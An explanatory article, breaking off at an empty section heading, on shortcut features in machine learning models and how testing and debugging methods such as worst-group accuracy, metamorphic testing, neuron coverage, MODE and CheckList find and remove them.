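# Testing and Debugging Machine Learning Models to Find and Remove Shortcut Features

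## What shortcut features are and why ordinary test scores miss them

A shortcut feature is a property of the input that a machine learning model uses to predict the answer, even though it isn't part of the intended task, and that stops predicting the answer when conditions change. For example, a model that recognises cows by the grass around them does well on ordinary photographs of cows but badly on a photograph of a cow on a beach. It can still score very well in its developers' tests because the test photographs also have grass in them.

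Much of the research concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and return one of a fixed set of labels. Developers don't write a classifier's rule by hand. They collect examples with the correct labels attached, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often many millions) to minimize the average loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure answers, over those examples. The usual procedure, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss on a small batch of examples, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss depends only on the model's answers, so it does not penalize a model for getting them from the grass in a photograph.

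A model could also do well by memorising its examples. To check for this, developers randomly set aside part of the data before training and measure accuracy on this held-out test set. The random split makes the two parts statistically alike, as a check on memorising requires, but any accidental pattern in the collected data then appears in both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A model could classify these pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position, and all three rules would score equally well on any test set with the same layout. The simple network trained on the pictures had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no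 longer matched the label.

The same thing happens with real photographs and with cues that people can barely see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so that each class tended to have its own JPEG compression setting. When the link between class and setting was strong, networks trained on these photographs became less accurate on the original test photographs but more accurate on test photographs recompressed in the same pattern.

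### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

A spurious correlation is an association in the data between a label and a property irrelevant to the task. Reliance is a model's use of a feature, and it shows when changing that feature alone changes the output. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They treat the correlation as a property of the data and say a shortcut arises only when a model bases its decisions on it.

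Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more time near water than other birds do. Others come from the way people gathered the data, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures and nobody signs the rest. Which properties count as irrelevant depends on the task. A model that classifies habitats, for example, should rely on the water rather than the bird.

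A model may or may not use a feature that correlates with the label as a shortcut. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) put this in statistical terms in *Bias in the Shadows* for classifiers of encrypted network traffic, some of which had relied on timestamps in the packet headers to tell mobile apps apart. They argue that any feature a model exploits as a shortcut must share some information with the label, but that sharing information doesn't mean the model exploits the feature. The first claim needs some qualification, because two features can each be uninformative alone but decisive together. Ranking features by their association with the label is still a reasonable way to look for candidate shortcuts, though it doesn't show whether the model uses them.

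### Birds and backgrounds

The field's standard example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training data, 95% of each class appear on the background typical of that class, and 5% appear on the other.

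Take a model that ignores the bird and reads only the background. It is right on the 95% and wrong on every one of the remaining 5%, so it scores 95% overall, and it will score 95% again on any held-out test set with the same mixture. The failure becomes visible after sorting the pictures into groups, one for each combination of label and feature:

| Group | Share of its class | Accuracy of a background-only model |
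|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 95% | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 0% |
| Landbird on land | 95% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 0% |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest, here 0%.

Real networks are less extreme. A standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. The average stayed high because exceptions are rare. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. If accuracy drops 40 points on a group that makes up 1.2% of the data, the average falls by only about half a point. The training scores didn't reveal the problem either, because the network classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions, without learning a rule that worked on new exceptions.

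The same pattern appears in text. In the MultiNLI dataset, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to use words such as "never" and "nothing" in contradictions. When examples were split into six groups by label and whether they contained negation, a language model trained on the dataset scored 82.5% on average but 65.7% on the worst group.

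To compute worst-group accuracy, someone must already suspect that the background is a shortcut and must have labeled it in every test picture. A low score is also only indirect evidence that the model relies on the background, because a group may be hard for other reasons or have too few examples to learn from.

### Cases outside the laboratory

A well-documented case involves chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on held-out images from those sources but 0.815 on images from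 Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

A model's score can drop at a new hospital for many reasons, including different patients and different labelling habits. Zech and colleagues therefore drew training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between two sources, Mount Sinai and NIH. When 5% of patients at each source had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images from those sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because they rest on only 39 pneumonia images (the 0.641 could lie anywhere from 0.552 to 0.730). The rise in the held-out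 score is clear, however, and it occurred even though the disease had not become easier to see.

The pneumonia detector may have identified the hospital from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token is a good candidate, but the experiment did not confirm that the detector used it, although people often retell the study as if it had. Zech and colleagues saw the response to the token in a separate network, which they had trained to name the hospital. That network also found usable clues to the hospital in most other regions of the image, so covering the token would probably not have helped.

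Models for detecting COVID-19 later showed the same weakness. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems, and collecting the training images from a single region did not fix the problem.

Testing a model at other hospitals does not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, so the tube is visible in many X-rays labeled with the condition. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Such a network works best on patients who have already been treated. Zech and colleagues warned that it might do well at other hospitals too, because the cue comes from common medical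 practice. It would still miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

Pedersen and colleagues' classifier, built on the newer medical model MedCLIP, shows a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. This is weak evidence of improvement because a program assigned the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and three of the five images the researchers inspected by eye showed a drain despite being labeled as having none.

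Large language models also learn shortcuts. Shaib (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that models associate a subject area with the grammatical patterns its training questions happened to use, and that these patterns can override a question's meaning. The effect appeared in the open models OLMo-2 and Llama-4-Maverick and in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Why training favours the easy cue

In the bird data, the correct rule would score 100%, better than the background, yet training does not simply find it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved why for a small case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they agree, so neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share λ of the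 examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

They then followed a two-layer network through gradient descent. At first the weights for the shortcut and for the real signal both grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets a head start larger by a factor of about √*d*, because it lowers the loss by itself while the signal needs two weights to line up. Before long the network's output depends only on the third number. The network then gets the majority examples right by a wide margin, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the push towards the real rule shrinks exponentially as the shortcut strengthens. As *d* grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the exceptions, after about as much training as would have been enough to learn the real rule without the shortcut.

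The theorem holds only if the share of exceptions, λ, shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows. With a larger, fixed share, simulated networks did learn the signal later in training, in separate neurons, but kept the shortcut alongside it. In a single idealised neuron, the signal then grows at a rate of 2λ(1−λ) log((1−λ)/λ), or about 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the right rule takes a long time to learn when exceptions are rare. How far this applies to large networks is an open question. Ease of learning is also not the only factor, since Steinmann and colleagues note that models also prefer a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than it is.

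### Equal scores, different models

Some shortcuts raise the best attainable test score. Doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, and the marks can carry information that is not in the picture of the lesion, so the highest-scoring model has to use them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that much of the trouble comes instead from underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, even with the data and the design fixed. Which model it returns then depends on incidental choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

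Researchers trained 50 copies of one image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's standard score did little to predict how well it handled them. All 50 copies learned from the same data, so this variation suggests that the data alone did not determine the weakness.

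In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so counting brackets and checking their nesting gave the same answers. Every network scored at least 99% on validation data. They then tested the networks on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but do not nest. Some networks had been counting and some had been checking the nesting. A few judged the new strings by their first symbol. They cannot have been using that rule on the familiar data, because it gets half the negative examples there wrong.

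Recent speech models with nearly equal held-out scores can also differ widely on other data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one pretrained speech recogniser six times with different seeds. The word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings but by up to 8.57 points on another dataset, where the model with the best held-out score did worst. A shortcut found in one trained copy may therefore be missing from the next, and retraining may introduce a different one.

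### The working cycle

Developers find and remove shortcuts in a cycle, which the paper introducing the testing tool AdaTest named the test-fix-retest loop. They first look at the model's errors, the data or the model's internal workings to identify a feature the model might be using. To confirm that the model relies on it, they change only that feature and check whether the output changes. If it does, they repair the model, for instance by retraining it on data in which the feature is no longer correlated with the label. They then retest for the original fault and for regressions, which are behaviours that were correct before the repair and are wrong after it. The results guide the next round, and they continue until a round reveals few new faults.

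## How testing and debugging a model compares with testing and debugging a program

The test-fix-retest loop resembles how programmers test and debug ordinary software. They start from a specification, which states what the program should do, and write tests for it. They judge the outputs with an oracle, such as a list of correct answers. They then measure how much of the program the tests exercise, trace each failure to a fault in the code, fix it and rerun the old tests. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 144 papers and laid out nearly the same sequence for machine learning. Each stage has a counterpart for a trained model, though some are only approximate.

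| Stage | For a program | For a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A statement of what each function must do | Labelled examples, plus expectations that people mostly leave unwritten |
| Test oracle | The specification, or a trusted older version | Human labels, a known relation between two inputs, or agreement between models |
| Unit test | A call to one function with a known answer | An input with an expectation, run through the whole model |
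| Coverage | Share of lines or branches that the tests run | Share of neurons that the tests activate |
| Fault localisation | A search for the faulty lines | A search for neurons or training examples linked to the error |
| Patch | An edit to those lines | Usually retraining on different data |
| Regression suite | Old tests, all of which must still pass | Old tests and held-out data, on which error rates must not rise |

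Ordinary tests work on the ordinary code in a machine learning system, such as the script that loads the images. The trained model itself is harder to compare with a program, because no programmer wrote the rule it follows.

### Incomplete specifications

A programmer can completely specify a sorting function by requiring it to return the same numbers in ascending order, but nobody can write a complete specification for recognizing a photograph of a waterbird. The labelled examples have to serve as the specification, and they don't specify that the answer should come from the bird. The background-only model from the Waterbirds example therefore meets the specification on 95% of the training pictures, even though it ignores the bird.

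Developers also don't expect a model to be right every time, so one wrong answer is not a fault the way one wrongly sorted list from a program is. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) treats errors as tolerable while their share stays within a statistical limit, but someone has to choose the limit. *MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a debugging tool of that name, calls a model buggy if its accuracy on some label is lower than it would be with ideal training data. Nobody can calculate that ideal figure, so in practice the paper counts any gain in test accuracy as a fix. By that standard, making a model rely more on a shortcut would also count as a fix if the shortcut held in the test data.

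### Tests without a known answer

The oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct. Human labels are the usual oracle for a model, but they are expensive, and some are hard to produce at all. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble judging a file without running it.

Metamorphic testing gets around the missing label by checking a known relation between two inputs and their outputs. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.2 and for π − 1.2. For a classifier *f* and an alteration *T* that shouldn't matter, such as slightly darkening a photograph, the tester checks whether *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). Other metamorphic tests expect the output to change in a known way. If a tester blends two photographs 70 to 30, the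 expected output is the same blend of their labels.

A pair of road pictures from Pei and colleagues works as a metamorphic test. A self-driving model correctly steered left on the original picture but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. A tester can see that something is wrong without labeling the darker picture.

The relation must hold, however, and it would fail if the darkening were strong enough to hide the road. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading software engineering venues on testing deep learning models (neural networks with many layers). They observed that researchers generally assume an altered input keeps its label, and none of the 30 papers properly checked this.

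A model can also pass a metamorphic test by making the same mistake on both the original and the altered input. The background-only bird classifier would pass if a tester mirrored or darkened the picture, because the water would still be there, but it would fail if the tester replaced the water with land. So a metamorphic test exposes a shortcut only if someone thinks of an alteration that changes the shortcut feature.

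DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues' tool, uses a different substitute for labels, called differential testing. It gives the same input to several models built for the same task and flags any disagreement, since they can't all be right. This method can miss shortcuts, because models trained on similar data may all learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer.

Unit tests are also less useful for locating faults in a model than in a program. Programmers test functions one at a time so that a failure points to a small piece of code. Zhang and colleagues note that it is much less obvious how to divide a machine learning system into parts that can be tested separately. The "unit tests" in a tool such as AdaTest are inputs to the whole model, so a failure doesn't show which part is at fault.

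### Neuron coverage

Code coverage shows which parts of a program its tests have never run. Suppose a program fails only when a 32-bit input has one particular value. A random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of using that value, but a coverage report will show that no test has entered the branch that handles it.

Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because every input runs through the same code. In most of the models that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small units that each turn several incoming numbers into one output. They therefore proposed neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its output is above a threshold *t* for at least one input in the test set:

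neuron coverage = (number of neurons with an output above *t* on at least one test input) ÷ (total number of neurons)

In their illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, so the coverage is 5/8, or 0.625.

An even smaller network makes it possible to follow the whole calculation, and to see why full coverage can miss a shortcut. Its input is two numbers. The shape *s* is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background *g* is +1 for water and −1 for land. Four hidden neurons calculate max(0, *s*), max(0, −*s*), max(0, *g*) and max(0, −*g*). The network combines them into the score *s* + 3*g* and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive, so the background always outvotes the shape. With a threshold of 0, three test pictures give these results:

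| Test picture | Active neurons | Coverage so far | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | max(0, *s*), max(0, *g*) | 2/4 = 50% | +4 | Waterbird (right) |
| Landbird on land | max(0, −*s*), max(0, −*g*) | 4/4 = 100% | −4 | Landbird (right) |
| Waterbird on land | max(0, *s*), max(0, −*g*) | 4/4 = 100% | −2 | Landbird (wrong) |

Two pictures are enough for full coverage, and the network gets both right. The picture that exposes the shortcut doesn't increase coverage, because the neurons it activates have each been activated separately by other pictures. The same problem affects Pei and colleagues' motivating example, an imagined network that mistakes a clown for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are active together. Pictures of an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without any picture of a clown.

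DeepXplore creates new tests by combining neuron coverage with differential testing. It starts from a picture that all the models put in the same class, picks one of the models and one neuron that no test has activated yet, and changes the picture in small steps to increase

*P*(others) − λ₁*P*(chosen) + λ₂*a*

Here *P*(others) is the sum of the probabilities that the other models assign to the original class, *P*(chosen) is the probability that the chosen model assigns to it, and *a* is the neuron's output. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. At each step, the tool calculates a gradient much as in training, but changes the picture instead of the weights. The user can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as making every pixel darker by the same amount or adding small black patches that look like dirt on the lens. When the chosen model's prediction differs from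 the others', the tool saves the picture as a test.

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 models for tasks that included driving and malware detection. On average, it found an input on which models disagreed within one second on a laptop, and its inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random inputs. Retraining on its inputs improved accuracy by up to 3% compared with retraining on as many random or adversarial inputs (inputs with small changes designed to make a model fail). These results don't establish that coverage helped find the faults, because the tool also searches directly for disagreement.

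### Does coverage track fault finding?

Several later studies concluded that high neuron coverage mostly does not help find faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search used with it. High coverage can also be very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost every neuron, and it reports that unusual failures were still left to find.

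Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that aiming for higher neuron coverage could even make tests worse. Test sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, their inputs looked less natural, and the models' predictions on them favoured particular classes more.

Ghamizi and colleagues tested the relation between neuron coverage and faults on six models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided 1,000 test pictures at random into 40 buckets and compared each bucket's neuron coverage with the model's accuracy on it. If high coverage pointed to faults, coverage and accuracy would be negatively correlated. On unaltered pictures the correlation was positive for all six models, from 0.05 to 0.69. The weaker values may be noise, since each bucket held only 25 pictures.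 The correlation also changed with the threshold, which is harder to explain as noise. For one model under adversarial attack, it was −0.69 with a threshold of 0.25 and +0.79 with a threshold of 0.5.

They also tested whether neuron coverage helps to choose pictures for retraining. All six models were more accurate on unaltered pictures after extra training on the original data than after extra training that included pictures selected by neuron coverage, by 0.3 to 11.5 percentage points. Comparing a retrained model only with the model before retraining can therefore make the selected tests appear to cause an improvement that any extra training would have produced.

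Other researchers tried to save the idea with finer measures, for instance by dividing each neuron's output range into sections and counting how many the tests reach. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes results suggesting that the earlier measures do not easily combine good error detection with sensitivity to the variety of the tests. Neural Coverage (NLC), a newer measure from 2023, drops the thresholds and uses the variance and covariance of the neurons' outputs.

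Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that the NLC score can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers had proposed ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the two with smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test pictures 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest.

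Kim and colleagues do not reject coverage altogether, but they argue that it was never meant to measure how well tests find faults, since a single test that exposes a fault usually covers less of a program than a large set of tests that all pass. This is a fair point about ordinary software, where testers can use coverage to find code they have not run. Coverage is less useful for a network such as the one in the bird example, where 100% coverage still left two of the four kinds of picture untested.

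### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is by adding faults on purpose. Testers make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small error, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test that passes on the original but fails on a mutant "kills" that mutant. The score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

DeepCrime, a tool for neural networks, creates mutants that imitate developers' common mistakes. Kim and colleagues used 101 of them to compare the CIFAR-10 test set with an altered version. The alterations moved each picture closer to the point where the model would change its answer, but not past it. NLC's designers had treated such pictures as a weak test set because they cause no new errors. The original pictures killed 44 mutants and the altered ones killed 46. A difference of two mutants doesn't show that the altered pictures are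 better tests, but it suggests they aren't much worse.

Mutants of a model are harder to interpret than mutants of a program. If the deliberate mistake is in the training, developers have to train the model again, and D'Amour and colleagues found, using 50 copies of one network, that a new random seed is enough to change a model's behaviour. A test may therefore fail on a mutant because of the seed rather than the mistake, so a fair comparison needs several training runs of both the original and the mutant. Researchers can still use the basic idea to study shortcuts, by planting one in a model and checking whether a detection method finds it.

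### Locating the fault

A programmer can often trace a failure to a few lines of code. A trained model's wrong answers can't be traced to particular lines, because the same code also produces its right answers. The rule the model has learned depends on its parameters, and Ma and colleagues observe that a misbehaviour usually involves many neurons. Their tool, MODE, looks for the neurons most responsible and uses them to choose new training data.

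Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits is poor at recognising the digit 1. MODE first chooses a layer to examine. It cuts the network off after one layer, freezes the remaining weights, attaches a new output layer and trains only that layer. It repeats this one layer deeper each time until adding a layer hardly changes the results, then chooses the layer before the added one. The weights connecting the chosen layer's neurons to the label "1", rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, measure how important each neuron is for that answer. Ma and colleagues call these rescaled weights a heat map, although they show the importance of neurons inside the model, not parts of the input.

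MODE makes one such map from pictures that the network correctly calls 1 and another from pictures that it wrongly calls 1. Subtracting the map for correct answers from the map for mistakes leaves high values on the neurons that matter mainly for the mistakes. The tool can score a new picture by multiplying each neuron's activity by its value on the difference map and adding up the products. To repair the digit 1, it selects pictures of 1s in which the misleading features are weak. It mixes these with three times as many random pictures, because using too many selected pictures lowered the final accuracy.

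In this example, retraining on 500 selected and 1,500 random pictures raised test accuracy on the digit from 81% to 91%. Retraining instead on all the misclassified pictures of the digit lowered the accuracy to 77%. The maps can also reveal something close to a shortcut. One network associated the digit 7 too strongly with the short bar that some people draw through it.

Across 15 networks for recognising handwritten digits and clothing, average accuracy on the faulty label rose from 75% to 93%, and accuracy over all labels rose from 85% to 93%. Ma and colleagues also compared MODE with random selection from the same pool of pictures. In a face recognition model, 1,000 inputs chosen with MODE raised accuracy on a faulty label from 65% to 84%, while 1,000 random inputs raised it to 72%. This suggests that the selection itself helped, beyond the effect of having more data.

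However, the networks had a lot of room for improvement because Ma and colleagues had trained them on only 30% of the available data. They also used the test set to decide when to stop retraining, which makes the final scores somewhat too favourable. They concluded that MODE introduced no new bugs, but their evidence was overall test accuracy, which can hide a failure on a small group. MODE also needs errors to analyse, so it could not make the second map if a shortcut gave the right answer on every available picture.

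The fault can also be in the training data. *Debugging Machine Learning* (Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu) describes a model that judged spelling corrections for the search engine Bing. A retrained version was more accurate overall but accepted changing "Portland or" to "Portland", which drops the abbreviation for Oregon. The paper's method searches for a small set of training examples whose labels, if changed, would make a retrained model get the case right. It returned examples such as "Dayton-TN" corrected to "Dayton" and "F-statistics" corrected to "statistics", both labelled "Perfect". These led the developers to a labelling error in one training file. When they fixed the file and retrained the model, the mistake disappeared and overall performance improved.

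This is closer to ordinary debugging than MODE is, because it found a specific cause that people could read and correct. But the Bing model's fault was a set of wrong labels. In data such as Waterbirds, every label is right and the shortcut comes from the mix of examples, so there may be no faulty item to find.

### What a patch can change

Developers usually fix a model by retraining it, which can change its behaviour on any input. A one-line edit can also break distant parts of a program, but programmers can read the edit and look up which functions depend on it. In one experiment, Ghamizi and colleagues took a model trained to resist adversarial attacks and trained it further on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 92.2% to 95.7%, but its accuracy under a strong attack fell from 66.6% to 19.7%. A developer who tested it only on unaltered pictures would have seen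 the improvement and missed the loss of resistance to attacks.

Failures in a model also have many near-duplicates. If a model misclassifies a picture, it will probably misclassify thousands of versions that differ from it by a few pixels. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore argue that the number of failures a tool generates is a poor measure of how good the tool is, since anyone can turn one failure into many. Of the 30 papers they reviewed, 16 relied on this or another unsuitable measure.

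Near-duplicates can also make a repair look better than it is. If developers retrain a model on altered copies of some test pictures and then test it on the same pictures, the model has already seen most of what is in the test. When Ghamizi and colleagues made this mistake on purpose, with pictures selected by neuron coverage, one model's apparent accuracy rose from 88.0% to 95.2%, and from 50.4% to 62.7% under attack. Developers can avoid the problem by making the new training pictures only from training data and keeping the test pictures apart. Of the 30 papers, 21 did no retraining, and none of the other nine fully took this precaution.

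### How practitioners debug models

In ordinary debugging, programmers gather information about a failure, form a hypothesis about its cause and test the hypothesis before applying a fix. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners to learn whether people who work on image models debug this way. The interviewers described an imaginary model that recognises rooms for blind people and asked whether it was ready for use. The sample pictures contained deliberate problems. For example, a television appeared in every living room and in no other kind of room, so a model could have used it as a shortcut.

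Most participants skipped the testing step. They guessed at a cause, changed the data or the model, and checked whether accuracy improved. Only three tested a hypothesis in some other way, although a direct test would probably take less time than retraining. One of them suggested covering everything that wasn't white in a picture of a kitchen and seeing whether the model became more confident that the picture showed a kitchen.

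Few participants looked for wrong features without being prompted. Of those with moderate or long experience with image models, 75% discussed hidden failures only after the interviewers raised the subject. Some knew that a model could be right for the wrong reason but gave it low priority. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore", referring to a kind of heatmap. A few didn't regard an irrelevant feature as an error at all if the answers were correct. Participants also disagreed about when a model is good enough to release.

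The participants had no real model to run, so the interviews may understate how much they test in their daily work. Even so, their habits are poorly suited to finding shortcuts, which tend to produce high accuracy and few visible errors.

A lack of suitable tools may be part of the reason. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, report that current tools can alert developers to a problem, such as a drop in accuracy, but often don't help them understand its cause. Some interviewees relied on print statements and their own small scripts. One found that a model performed badly on names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, then collected more data with such names and retrained the model. These findings are preliminary, since they come from four interviews, all with academic researchers.

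### Why the cycle may transfer anyway

Defenders of the comparison can accept most of these criticisms and still claim that the cycle of testing, finding causes and improving carries over to models, even where a particular technique, such as coverage, does not. Cadamuro and colleagues describe model development as this cycle, as they would almost any kind of engineering. The Bing case followed the full cycle, from a single odd answer to a corrected training file. It is one success, reported by the people who built the method, but it shows that the cycle can work on a model too large for anyone to inspect by hand.

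The cycle of testing and debugging needs different units and a different measure of success for a model than for a program. Ghamizi and colleagues define machine learning testing as revealing or creating failures that developers could use to improve the model, and they judge a testing method by how much the model improves on independent data. This makes near-duplicate failures less of a problem, because a method that finds a thousand copies of one failure is credited only for the improvement they lead to. Testers can also group related inputs into a topic and count it as one bug if the model fails on it much more often than it does in general.

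The missing specification is harder to replace. A tester can write down one expectation at a time, for example that a bird's label shouldn't change with its background, and test the model against it. Each test adds a small piece to the specification, but it covers only features someone has thought of. Much of the work on shortcuts therefore goes into finding candidates that nobody had suspected.

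## Searching for failures with tests

A tester with no particular shortcut in mind can start from the model's mistakes. If many of the inputs it gets wrong share a property, that property is a candidate shortcut. Several methods look for such patterns using only the model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on commercial models that customers can query but not inspect. Ordinary test data contain few useful mistakes, because a shortcut usually gives the right answer there. Testers therefore write new inputs, find them in large collections, or use a program to sort through the few errors they have.

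### Templates written by hand

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models by hand. The tester fills in a grid with capabilities as rows and types of test as columns. The capabilities are ones that most language tasks need, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events.

| Test type | Expectation | Example for a model that judges sentiment |
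|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A simple input gets the right answer | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral |
| Invariance | A harmless edit leaves the answer unchanged | Replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline |
| Directional | An edit moves the answer in a known direction | Adding "You are lame" must not make the tweet more positive |

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic tests, so they need no labels.

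To get many cases from one idea, the tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each slot. Ten negations, ten verbs and twenty things give 2,000 sentences, all of which should be negative. The failure rate is the share the model gets wrong. The tool also uses a language model to suggest words for a slot, and the tester sorts them.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in late 2019. One template put neutral words between a negation and a positive word, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Microsoft's service failed on 98.4% of these sentences, and Google's and Amazon's failed on all of them. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, failed on 74.0% and 30.2%, although they were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on the held-out film reviews that contained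 a negation. Measuring accuracy separately on reviews with negation would therefore have revealed little of the problem.

Some of the tests come close to exposing a shortcut directly. In one, a question-answering model had to name the doctor after reading that one person was not a doctor and another was. When the doctor had a woman's name and the other person had a man's, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. With the genders swapped, it was wrong 3.2% of the time. For "secretary", the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%. The template kept the rest of the wording the same, so the difference must come from the names.

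Ribeiro and colleagues studied whether the method helps other people by giving 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. A third worked unaided, a third received the list of capabilities, and a third received the list and the template tool. Participants in these groups found an average of 2.2, 5.5 and 6.2 bugs, respectively, that they considered worth fixing. The template tool raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198 but added less than one bug to the average, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the list of capabilities.

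A team at Microsoft also spent about five hours testing its own sentiment model with CheckList and found many previously unknown bugs, even though the model had been through many rounds of fixes. But a person still has to think of each test, and a template covers only the wordings that fit it.

### People trying to fool a model

Another approach is to ask many people to try to make the model fail. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built a website for this, described in *Dynabench*. A person writes an input they expect the model to get wrong, sees its answer immediately and tries again. Other people then check whether the model was wrong. Once there are enough examples, researchers train a stronger model, and the next round tests that one.

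Across Dynabench's first four tasks, the share of examples that were confirmed model errors ranged from 33.2% for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) to 43.9% for hate speech detection. The best models of the time scored over 90% on standard tests of natural language inference. The Dynabench figures don't estimate how often a model fails in normal use, because the people writing the examples were trying to make it fail.

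Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that the method can produce unnatural text and that writers may focus on one model's particular weakness. It is also expensive, at about $1.00 per example in an earlier project of this kind, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for ordinary datasets. In the sentiment task, writers who edited a real review produced more varied sentences than writers who started from nothing.

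Dynabench also has a drawback for finding shortcuts, because it collects individual failures. Writers can add a guess about why the model failed, but someone still has to work out which failures belong together.

### AdaTest's Testing Loop

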